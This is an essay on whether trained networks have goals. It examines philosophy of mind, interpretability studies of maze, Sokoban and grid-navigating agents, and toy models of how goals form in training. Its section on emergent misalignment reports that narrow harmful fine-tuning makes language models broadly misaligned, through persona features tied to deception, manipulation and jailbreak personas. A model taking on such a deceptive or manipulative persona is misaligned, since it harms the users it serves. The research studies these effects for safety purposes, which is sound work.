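Lewis's definition requires something to occupy the causal role, but the occupant need not be a separate part. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires requires more. It requires them to be discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and separately effective, so that one can cause an action while another has no effect. In their example, Alice wants to talk to her research assistant and to send some e-mail, and she knows she can do both at her office. We can still say that she went there to talk to her assistant and that the e-mail had nothing to do with it, which makes sense only if her beliefs and desires are discrete and separately effective.

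They then trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The network processed all 16 through the same four hidden units, and no group of connections stored any single statement. When they trained another network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", its weights were different throughout, and they could find nothing in it that corresponded to the added belief. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the ordinary kind. The same reasoning would apply to desires, although their network had no goals.

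Lewis denies that ordinary psychology makes such a strong claim. One can cut up a page of sentences so that one piece contains only the statement that Collingwood, a suburb of Melbourne, is east of Fitzroy, another suburb. Any piece of a map that shows this also shows something about the suburbs' border and shapes. If the mind is like a map, people have beliefs the way they have the blues, and there may be no such thing as a single belief. Lewis thinks ordinary psychology leaves open whether the mind is like the page or the map, but he points out that on the map view a single belief can't occupy a causal role. A network might likewise act on an overall scheme of preferences without any one state being its desire for the coin. One could then ask when the scheme formed, but not when that desire did.

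Ramsey and his co-authors were also too quick to infer from shared units that nothing is separable. Suppose a network carries a goal signal g and a belief signal b on two units, with activations

h₁ = g + b and h₂ = g − b.

Each unit mixes the two signals, but adding the same amount to both units changes the goal signal, g = ½(h₁ + h₂), and leaves the belief signal, b = ½(h₁ − h₂), unchanged. The realizer of the goal is then a direction in activation space. Hilton's team came close to separating a belief-like state this way when they blinded their CoinRun agent to buzzsaws.

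### The dispute over a goal slot

Carlsmith's clean goal-directedness amounts to what people sometimes call a goal slot, a place in the network whose content could be swapped to give it a different goal. Belrose and Pope object that this would take more resources. Beren Millidge argues similarly in *Orthogonality is Expensive* (2023) that a system needs more resources to be able to pursue any goal equally well. A system with a fixed goal can store the right responses directly, but one whose goal might change must keep more general knowledge and work out its responses anew.

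In a small maze, a planner can take more memory and computation than a lookup table. Suppose the maze is a square grid of 100 cells with an exit that never moves. A table with one arrow per cell solves it, and at two bits per arrow the table takes up 200 bits. A planner needs one bit for each of the 180 borders between neighboring cells to record whether there is a wall, seven bits for the exit's location, and a search program. It is smaller than the table only if the search program takes up fewer than 13 bits, and no working search program is that small. The planner also has to search the maze before it moves, while using the table only requires looking up an arrow.

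The result changes if the exit can be in any of the 100 cells. A separate table for each exit would bring the total to 20,000 bits, but the planner stays the same size. Hubinger and colleagues likewise argued in 2019 that training might favor search as a compact way to produce complicated behavior. Neither calculation shows what real networks do, because gradient descent doesn't minimize program length, and a network with a fixed number of layers can run only a limited number of search steps before each move.

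The compression argument also supports reusable search more than it supports a slot for the final goal. An agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a chest could use one search procedure for all three, with each object as the target in turn. Researchers might then find a slot and change its content, sending the agent to the door before it has the key. But the slot would hold subgoals, and the tendency to pursue them in an order that ends at the chest might be fixed in many other parts of the agent. In CoinRun, the obstacles varied between training levels while the coin always lay at the right-hand end. Training may therefore have rewarded flexible ways of getting past obstacles, but it never rewarded the ability to switch destinations.

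### Separable realizers, spread-out realizers and habits

Suppose a robot mouse has learned to find cheese in 20 different rooms. For room i, let mᵢ be +1 if turning right leads to the cheese and −1 if turning left does, and let aᵢ be the mouse's turn, with the same signs. One way to build the mouse is

aᵢ = g · mᵢ,

where g is a single number, +1 for seeking cheese and −1 for avoiding it. This mouse has a separable realizer. Changing g reverses its behavior in all 20 rooms and leaves its knowledge of where the cheese is intact. If cheese makes it ill in one room, one update to g is enough to make it avoid cheese everywhere.

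Another mouse has 20 separate numbers, aᵢ = wᵢ, and training has set each to the correct turn. It behaves exactly like the first mouse until cheese makes it ill in one room. It then learns to turn away in that room but goes on as before in the other 19. Dennett could still say that it wanted cheese, since that was a short, accurate summary of what it did. For Lewis, nothing in the mouse occupies the role of that desire, because it has only a collection of habits. An animal's habits may not even serve a single end. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes an ant that forages as usual by day, but has a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it.

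A mouse might also have a realizer spread over its whole organization. When cheese makes it ill, many of its internal states shift together and it avoids cheese in every room, so it passes the devaluation test. But a researcher could not reverse its turns with any single change without also damaging its ability to find its way. Carlsmith's Bob, whose compassion is part of both his values and his abilities, is a human example. The mouse has a goal under Lewis's definition, since a state of the whole system can occupy a causal role, but it has no goal slot.

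Behavior in the devaluation test distinguishes the collection of habits from the other two cases. Researchers have to intervene on the system's internals to tell a separable realizer from a spread-out one. A successful intervention is good evidence of a separable realizer, but a failed one is weak evidence against it, because the researchers may have tried the wrong directions.

Whether two systems have the same realizer also depends on how one describes it. Lewis imagines two calculators, each with a switch that determines which of two registers stores a carried digit. If the switches are set differently, one could say that different registers play the same role, but he prefers to say that the selected register plays it in both machines. Similarly, some language models keep an induction mechanism while the attention heads that carry it out change during training, and a description at the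 right level might pick out one realizer throughout.

Things with the same goal can have different realizers. All cheese-seekers have some state that plays the role, but Lewis argues that this general property doesn't cause anything. He compares citing it as a cause to saying that meat cooked because it was either fried in one suburb or boiled in another. Only the particular realizer causes behavior, so only the realizer could have the kind of history a circuit has.

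### Goals in language models

Language models make the question harder because a prompt can give them a goal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, compares two views of what a language model would need in order to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists, including Dennett, go by how well beliefs and desires explain the model's behavior. Representationalists also require internal states that represent things and have the right effects. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take the interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

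Goldstein and Levinstein write that, for an interpretationist, coding agents are striking new evidence. These agents divide a task into parts, write and test code in many files, and try something else when a plan fails. They can also pass a simple kind of devaluation test. If the user says halfway through that she no longer wants a certain feature, a competent agent stops working on it at once, without any change to its weights. But that goal was stated in the prompt. Training may instead have added a tendency to adopt goals from prompts, and whether that tendency is itself a goal is a further question.

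Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of language models may be the most serious problem, since a small change of wording can lead to very different behavior. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or there might be one stable goal behind all the conversations, such as pleasing the user, and the model may sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

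These replies differ on what training produced. If each conversation has its own agent, training produced only the machinery for adopting goals, and the goals themselves come and go with the activations. If pleasing the user is the goal behind everything the model does, training produced that goal. A version of devaluation might help decide between the replies. A researcher could change the model's estimate of what pleases the user in one kind of conversation and see whether its behavior shifts in unrelated kinds, as the first robot mouse's did in all 20 rooms.

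Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive, but they think the question is easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to what happens inside a language model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes using that access to look for attitudes to whole propositions as well as for single concepts, and eventually to keep a log of a system's beliefs and desires as they change. Researchers who find the concept of a disaster in a network, for instance, don't yet know whether the network believes that a disaster has happened or wants one to happen.

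Decoding the whole proposition from the activations would not be enough to identify a goal either. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, explain that on the mainstream view, believing that the light is on and wanting it to be on both involve a representation of the same fact, but the desire motivates a person to get the light on. A probe could detect that representation without showing which attitude it belongs to. A researcher could test this by strengthening the representation and watching what the system does. If it starts reading, it seems to believe the light is already on, and if it looks for the switch, it seems to want the light on.

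### Thermostats and twins

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, so one could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. If that is enough for a goal, goals are everywhere and we learn little by finding one. The thermostat passes something like the devaluation test, one of the two tests for animals, because turning the dial changes its behavior at once, without any trial and error. The dial setting is also a separable realizer. But the thermostat fails the other test. If somebody connects its switch to an air conditioner, it will go on cooling a cold room, because nothing in it detects what the switch does. Kenton's criterion also excludes it, unless one counts the thermostat and its designer as a single system, since the designer would have wired it differently if the switch had a different effect.

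An engineer could build a heating system that learns which switches warm the room, and that system might pass both tests. Lewis could reply that a desire ordinarily has a much larger role, which includes interacting with many beliefs and other desires, and that how much of this role a state must fill is vague. Morgan and Piccinini face a similar problem with representations. They argue that theories of what an internal state is about apply too widely unless they also specify how the system uses the state, and that even with this addition, plants have representations. They leave the question of what makes a representation distinctively mental to further work. A study of learned goals can leave that question open too, if it reports which tests a system passed and doesn't treat a dial as evidence of the whole role.

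The other objection is that a goal's content may depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a liquid called XYZ looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Oscar, on Earth, believes that water falls from clouds. His double on the other planet has never encountered water, so many philosophers say that the double's belief is about XYZ, even though he and Oscar have the same relevant internal states. By the same reasoning, two networks with identical circuits could have different goals.

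Lewis accepts that people may describe the two beliefs this way, but he denies that all content works like that. Oscar and his double both believe that the stuff they have heard called "water" falls from clouds, and that square pegs don't fit round holes. Lewis calls what they share narrow content. It depends on the causal roles of their internal states and not on which things they have encountered, so it is the kind of content that research on circuits might explain.

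For Lewis, narrow content still isn't entirely internal, because it depends on the role that a state typically plays in members of the same kind. This lets him say that a madman can be in pain even if his pain has none of the usual effects. For people the relevant kind is usually obvious, but a network could be grouped with its exact copies or with every network that the same training process might produce. Suppose an internal state makes most of those networks approach coins but makes one run away. The odd network wants coins, despite running from them, if the kind includes all of those networks, but it wants to avoid coins if the kind includes only its copies. The narrower kind is more useful for predicting what that network will do.

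## What has been found inside trained agents

One of the first networks in which researchers looked for a goal was closely related to Koch and colleagues' maze agent, which kept going to the upper right corner after they had moved the cheese. This network was trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top right five-by-five block. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. The team could predict whether it would do so with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for walking distance, which suggests that cheese close by in the image triggers the pursuit.

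About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the cheese's location. The team replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent if the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze. However, the agent was hard to steer to some places, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

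Mini and colleagues take these channels to represent a goal. Their edits show that the channels influence the agent's moves, but the channels may only carry information about where the cheese is, while some other part of the network makes the agent go there. Subtracting the layer's response to the cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. To find the desire itself, researchers would need an edit that made the agent avoid cheese it could still locate, as reversing g did in the robot mouse.

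### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent trained on this game plans ahead.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design in 2019. It is "model-free", which means its programmers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It has three layers, each with 32 memory channels for every square of an eight-by-eight board, and it updates them three times before each move. Such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. They may be using the time to plan, or complicated rules of thumb may produce the same effect, so Bush's team looked inside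 the agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They looked for two concepts, each of which labels every square. The first is the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, and the second is the direction it will push when it next moves a box off the square. Either label is "never" if that doesn't happen again. Across the board, the labels trace a route for the agent and a route for each box. Because the labels describe what the agent does later, the team could assign them only after an episode had ended.

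The team then trained linear probes to predict the labels. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. With five possible labels, each probe has 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The team scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for perfect labeling and falls with both false alarms and misses. In the middle layer, the probe for box pushes scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the four directions, while a comparison probe given nine squares of the actual board scored only 0.40 to 0.42. The probes for the agent's own movements scored about 0.8 in the later layers, against about 0.34 for the comparison.

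The activations for one square therefore contain information that the network has gathered from elsewhere on the board, as a plan would require.

Applying the probes after every update showed how the routes developed. Some grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. In some levels the first route was impossible, for instance because the agent could not get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaced it a few updates later. In others, two boxes had routes to the same target until one was redirected to a free target. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did.

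The team also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor immediately, but had to stand still for three steps first to do the same with the longest. This fits a search that works backward from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

### Steering the agent by its plans

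The team edited the plans to test whether they influence behavior. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short way. The team then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for the squares of the short way, and the vector for the direction that led along the long way to the activations at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

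| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so simply disturbing the activations can sometimes push the agent off the shorter route. But their results varied widely from one set to another, and the trained vectors did much better. This intervention is the main evidence that the decoded routes are plans and not just forecasts.

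Walls are also squares the agent never enters, so the vector for "never" may partly mean "wall". The edit may then have made the agent falsely believe there was a wall on the board and plan around it. When the team left out the "never" vectors, the edits succeeded less often, especially for the agent's own path.

Another experiment's result is hard to explain as a false belief about walls. The team built 200 levels with a corridor that the obvious first push would block, and the agent solved none of them without time to think. They then added a single directional vector at the corridor's entrance, as if the search had already worked back to that square. With this edit, and no "never" vector, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed. The result depended on the layer and the strength of the edit.

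Finding that an agent represents a plan does not show that it represents a goal. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so in each successful case the agent changed its route and still put every box on a target. The team had found how the agent represents its plan, but the edits left intact whatever made it put boxes on targets.

Other tests give more evidence about the goal. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, so no move could have any effect, the network still represented routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels these later vanished for unknown reasons. It also represented such routes on boards with five or six boxes, though it had trained only on boards with four. They conclude that the search has the implicit goal of connecting boxes to targets. They used probes to read the routes from the network's activations, and inferred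 the goal from what the routes had in common. So they still ascribe the goal from a pattern, but the pattern is in the activations instead of the agent's moves.

The agent also adapts when its actions have new effects. When the team added a wall across its planned route, the agent planned a new one. When they removed a wall, which opened a shortcut, the agent sometimes kept to the longer route, perhaps because it had stopped searching once it found a complete route. These are selected examples, and the team reported no success rate, but they suggest that the agent would handle the retreating food bowl better than the chicks did. For a devaluation test, researchers would have to make some target unattractive.

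### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush's team saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, out of 250 million in all. They trained new probes on each copy and measured how well the probes could decode the two concepts. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy could solve if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together, and copies with poorly developed plans gained little from the extra time. Most of the development happened early in training.

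This is a correlation across copies of one agent, and many things improve during the same stretch of training. For example, better perception of the board could have made both the plans more accurate and the extra time more useful.

Another problem is that the team defined the concepts in terms of the agent's own future moves. Early in training those moves are close to random, so no probe can predict them well, however the network represents its plans. As the agent becomes more consistent, the probe's score will tend to rise even if nothing inside the network resembles a plan.

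The team partly answers this by also measuring, for each copy, how much the decoded plan improved between the first and last of the 15 updates the agent made while standing still. Because this compares each copy with itself, a general rise in predictability can't easily explain the improvement. The improvement also appeared early, in the same copies that gained from extra time. The agent therefore likely gains from standing still because its plans get better, and the edits at the corridor's entrance also support this.

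Even so, the result concerns a representation and an ability that depends on it, not two parts of the planner. The team did not separately measure how the agent came to propose routes and how it came to reject bad ones. They also took their measurements from saved copies of the agent, without clamping anything. The finding is an important step toward a history of planning in this agent, but it does not show that parts of the planner needed one another to form.

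### How the network builds a route

Identifying such parts requires a more detailed account of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, for a network of the same design that sees the board as an image. They inspected all 96 of its channels and could read the plan from many of them without a probe. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right.

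They classified 59 channels as carrying routes. To check this, they erased those channels' memory of the previous step but left their response to the current image intact. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

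Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move in 10,000 ordinary situations. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for editing with a probe's vectors. For the channels that represent the agent's own path, direct editing worked 53.2 percent of the time and the probe's vectors 20.7 percent. Both figures are lower because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The researchers explain the gap between the two methods by the weight the probes also gave to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Such channels can help a probe make predictions, but editing them does nothing. So even when edits based on a probe work, the probe may not have isolated the mechanism.

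The weights between the channels show how a route forms:

1. One set of weights responds to boxes, targets and the agent in the image, and starts short pieces of route next to them.
2. Another set extends each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend routes also carry these values back along a route, and this can erase a route that leads nowhere.
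4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The team tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one stayed active after a couple of moves, but both did when the team cut the weights that let the two directions suppress each other. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The main analysis covers one network, but the team found the same kinds of weights in four others trained from different starting points. Training seems to produce much the same mechanism each time, at least here, which weakens the argument from multiple realizability for agents of this design.

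Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system with an inner objective. The network does generate several routes and choose among them, and the strength of a route's activation works like a score. Their claim is stronger than any Koch's team could make about the CoinRun agent, because it is based on weights and interventions as well as behavior.

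It is less clear what objective the score expresses. A route becomes strong if it starts from a box or a target and meets no obstacle, and the targets influence the choice of route through the weights that start routes there. These weights, together with the rule that lets the stronger route win, play much of the role of a desire to get boxes onto targets. But Hubinger's definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents, and one could argue that this network only has weights that make it behave as if it had one. In Lewis's terms, something does occupy the role, and the dispute is over whether it can be separated from the rest of the network.

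The network also has an apparent preference for short routes that it does not represent. It learned to choose them in training, where the agent lost 0.1 points for every step. The strength of a route's activation does not reflect its length, although an observer would naturally say that the agent wants to finish quickly. The agent usually takes the shorter route because each update extends a route by only a few squares, so a short one connects box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The tendency resembles the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program, but here training produced it, and researchers could explain where it came from.

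### A language model with a goal in its prompt

Language models are harder to study in this way, because their activations have no square-by-square layout that matches a board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They gave it text drawings of grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and it had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It chose good moves less often on larger grids and those with denser walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

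The team then trained probes to predict what each square contained: the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding. Each probe received the square's coordinates and the model's activations from just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network probe was right 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The neural network probe nearly always labeled the true goal square correctly, but it also labeled neighboring squares as the goal and often missed walls. Its top prediction for the location of the agent or the goal was, on average, less than two squares off.

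Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the probes that the model encodes its map nonlinearly. But their linear probe could hardly have succeeded. It gave each label k a score of the form

w_k · h + a_k x + b_k y + c_k,

where h stands for the activations and x and y for the coordinates. The activations and the coordinates enter as separate terms, so a change in h can shift the boundary between two labels across the grid but can't turn it. Even if the model had a separate, perfectly linear signal for every square, this probe could not have looked up the right signal for the square in question. A linear probe for each square would be a fairer comparison. The nonlinear probe's success still shows that the activations contain rough information about where things are.

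The team used the decoded maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many errors come from an imprecise internal picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. The result would be valuable if it holds up, because it is hard to distinguish poor knowledge from weak motivation using behavioral measures.

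The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, though. When the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even an arbitrary move will often be right on the decoded map. Overall, 86.9 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded map. Moves fitted the decoded maps better when the team allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives any move more chances to count as optimal. The maps may well describe the model's beliefs, but these comparisons don't establish that those beliefs caused its errors.

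The probes also predicted the model's next move, with 41.5 percent accuracy before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterward. For sequences of five or more moves, they were more accurate when using activations from before the reasoning. The decoded map also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from about 75 to 60 percent. Perhaps the model no longer needs as much of the map once it has chosen a move.

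To find out whether the model uses such information, the team copied activations between runs in which the agent or the goal stood in different places. When they copied one layer at a time, trying three layers, the model's chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. When they copied all layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the last token before the answer, the move always changed as expected. But replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid description is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so this confirms that the model reads the grid but doesn't show that it uses the map the probes found. The single-layer failures are only weak evidence that it doesn't use the map, because the other layers still carried the original information.

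In this study, the claims about both the map and the plan rest on probes. These claims concern the model's beliefs and means. The prompt supplied the goal, which was to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. Training had presumably taught the model to follow such instructions, but the experiment was not designed to find a goal that training had produced.

When the grid contained a key but no door to use it on, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

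The attraction to keys may also come from the prompt. It included an explanation that keys open doors and, under the heading "Important", a warning that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. A model that applied this advice too broadly would also go for useless keys. Giving the key an unfamiliar name and leaving out the explanation would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. Even if the attraction did come from training, it could be a habit triggered by the word "key", since on grids without a door the model made few mistakes and usually left the key alone.

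### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

This resembles the case of the robot mouse that learned to avoid cheese in all 20 rooms from one bad experience. If a language model had only a separate habit for each kind of task, learning to write insecure code should not have affected its advice on other matters, so something that many tasks share must have changed.

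*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes 2025 results from several teams that looked for a mechanism behind emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that separately fine-tuned models arrive at nearly the same direction in activation space, and Wang and colleagues found that single features resembling a persona can strengthen or weaken the misaligned behavior. The standard for such claims comes from a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, in which removing one direction stopped a model from refusing requests and adding it made the model refuse.

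In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. After fine-tuning, features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas used in jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) were stronger, while features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant were weaker. Steering with a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal. To learn where the features come from, the team searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to them, and found recurring stories about villains, domination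 and harmful agency.

These are interventions, so they provide better evidence than any probe could that the features influence behavior. The features could control a style, a persona or a goal. A style is a way of talking, such as sarcasm. A persona is a character that the model imitates, with a typical way of talking and perhaps typical aims. On the action-based definition, a goal would dispose the model to do whatever it believed would bring about a certain result.

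A high rate of harmful answers could reflect a villain's style, character or aims, because the three usually go together. Researchers could separate them by giving a steered model a choice between a rude answer that would help the user and a friendly one that would harm the user. A model with only a villain's style should prefer the rude answer, while a model that aimed at harm should prefer the friendly one and switch if it learned that the friendly answer was harmless. A model playing a villain might do either, depending on how well it could predict what a clever villain would do.

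For now, "persona" fits the evidence best. The strengthened features include both manners and methods, and the text behind them describes characters. Deception and manipulation suggest aims, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, but a model can also produce deceptive text because it is typical of the character, without choosing it for its effect. If the persona has goals, they would resemble those Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, which belong to the character in a conversation and not to the model as a whole.

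*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) separates the growth of a harmful persona from a general weakening of the model's good behavior. In its Qwen2.5 models, broad misalignment went with movement along a persona direction in the models' activations, not with the general weakening. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains small added matrices, moved the activations toward the persona, while training all the weights moved them away from it. The paper supports a causal role for the direction by transplanting it between models and by removing it. It also concludes that the persona is a partly shared subspace of several directions rather than one universal axis.

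*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is named after a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. A model damaged this way might give harmful answers without having taken on one harmful character. As a test, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift toward a harmful persona could happen without a collapse.

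It also remains uncertain how separable the disposition is. Steering with one feature can control a trait in a finished model, but that feature's direction is not necessarily the only place where training could have put the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues tried in 2025 to keep a trait from forming by penalizing its direction during fine-tuning, but training shifted to other directions that could represent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a mild penalty on misalignment features, which stopped working on a second pass through the data. The 2026 paper reports more success from removing the persona subspace completely throughout training, after which the misalignment did not return on a second pass.

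Researchers also reported in 2025 that a sudden change can occur inside a model partway through this kind of fine-tuning. Even a clear jump would not be enough to show that the internal change and the behavior form together. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* leaves it to future work to track its internal measures and the model's behavior together through fine-tuning, with harmless fine-tuning as a control.

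A jump of this kind also wouldn't show when the persona formed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* finds that a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, can already contain the persona direction without coherently expressing it as misaligned behavior. Fine-tuning would then strengthen an existing direction, and a sudden change would mark when the model began to use it. To learn how the persona formed, researchers would have to follow it through pre-training, when the model was being trained on the stories about villains.

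## When joint-formation results carry over to goals

Nobody has yet followed a goal through training the way researchers have followed the parts of an induction head. The four conditions below are a proposal for predicting when findings about circuits would apply to goals. The conditions and the calculations in this section are original, not results from the literature.

1. Something in the network fills the goal's causal role, so the goal has a realizer.
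2. The realizer has at least two parts that researchers can identify separately, without referring to the finished behavior. One might represent the target, and another might select actions that lead to it.
3. Each part is of little use in training without the other.
4. Both parts are still unformed when the training in question begins.

A mere habit of moving right has no goal to realize. Carlsmith's soft-hearted Bob has a goal but perhaps no separate parts.

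The requirement that each part be useless alone fails more easily than one might expect. If an agent has a critic, a representation of the target is useful before anything selects actions by it, because the critic has to predict reward. The coin feature in Jacob Hilton's CoinRun network, for example, raised the critic's estimate of success. Let g be the strength of the target representation and p that of the action selector, and give the critic its own term in the loss:

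L = ½(1 − gp)² + ½(1 − g)².

If g and p both start at 0.01, their product reaches half its final value at t ≈ 1.4 with the critic's term and at t ≈ 4.6 without it. The critic's term allows the target representation to develop before the action selector does, although the action selector still depends on the target representation.

The Sokoban player comes closer to meeting the conditions than any other agent studied so far. It learned from scratch, and Taufeeque's team found some weights that start routes at boxes and targets and others that extend those routes. But the weights that start routes may be useful before the others have formed, because a one-square route may already help when a box is next to a target.

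How much carries over depends on what is inside the agent.

| What is inside | What would carry over from circuit results |
|---|---|
| A separable realizer | If the other conditions hold, the timing: a plateau while both parts are weak, then rapid growth, and no plateau for one part if researchers supply the other |
| A realizer spread over the whole network | Very little. Researchers could find out when the agent began to pass devaluation tests, but they would have no separate parts to clamp |
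| Habits only | Nothing about a goal, though each habit may have a circuit with its own history |

### When a habit gets there first

In CoinRun, running right solves most of the task without any goal. To include this in the two-number model, let h be the part of the correct output that a habit already supplies:

L = ½(1 − h − gp)².

Gradient descent changes g at the rate p(1 − h − gp) and p at the rate g(1 − h − gp). Whatever the habit gets right no longer contributes to either signal. If h stays constant and g and p start at 0.01, gp reaches half its final value at

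t = ln((1 − h − 0.0001)/0.0001) / (2(1 − h)).

The table also includes cases in which the action selector is complete from the beginning.

| Habit h | Action selector p | Time for gp to reach half its final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts at 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | starts at 0.01 | 19 |
| 1 | starts at 0.01 | never forms |
| 0 | stays at 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | stays at 1 | 0.64 |

A habit that solves the whole task leaves no error to learn from, and g and p shrink very slightly. A habit that solves four fifths of the task makes joint formation about four times slower. But if the action selector already exists, this habit hardly affects how long the target representation takes to form, even though gp has only a fifth of the output left to supply.

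A habit can also win if h starts at 0 and is learned at the same time as the other two. Then g = 0.01 · e^h throughout, so g has only grown to about 0.027 by the time the habit has removed the error. The habit wins because it is a single number, so its growth doesn't depend on another number growing first.

More varied training can reverse this result. The robot mouse, which had to find cheese in several rooms, could have a separate habit for each of n rooms. The product gp works in all of them because it uses the mouse's information about where the cheese is. Each habit gets a signal only from its own room, while g and p get one from every room, so g = 0.01 · e^(nh). In the end, gp supplies less than 0.1 percent of the correct output with one room, 23 percent with five, and 78 percent with 20. This assumes that the mouse already has the information about where the cheese is, which a real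 network would also have to learn.

A habit can hide a goal. Suppose cheese makes both mice ill and one update reverses the sign of g. The 20-room mouse then turns away from cheese everywhere, because habit contributes +0.22 and the goal mechanism −0.78. The five-room mouse still turns toward the cheese, because habit contributes +0.77 and the goal mechanism only −0.23. It would fail a devaluation test even though it has a working goal mechanism.

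So far the habit has fallen a little short in every situation, but it could also work perfectly in most situations and fail in the rest. Suppose it is fully formed and works in 80 percent of levels:

L = 0.8 · ½(1 − h − gp)² + 0.2 · ½(1 − gp)².

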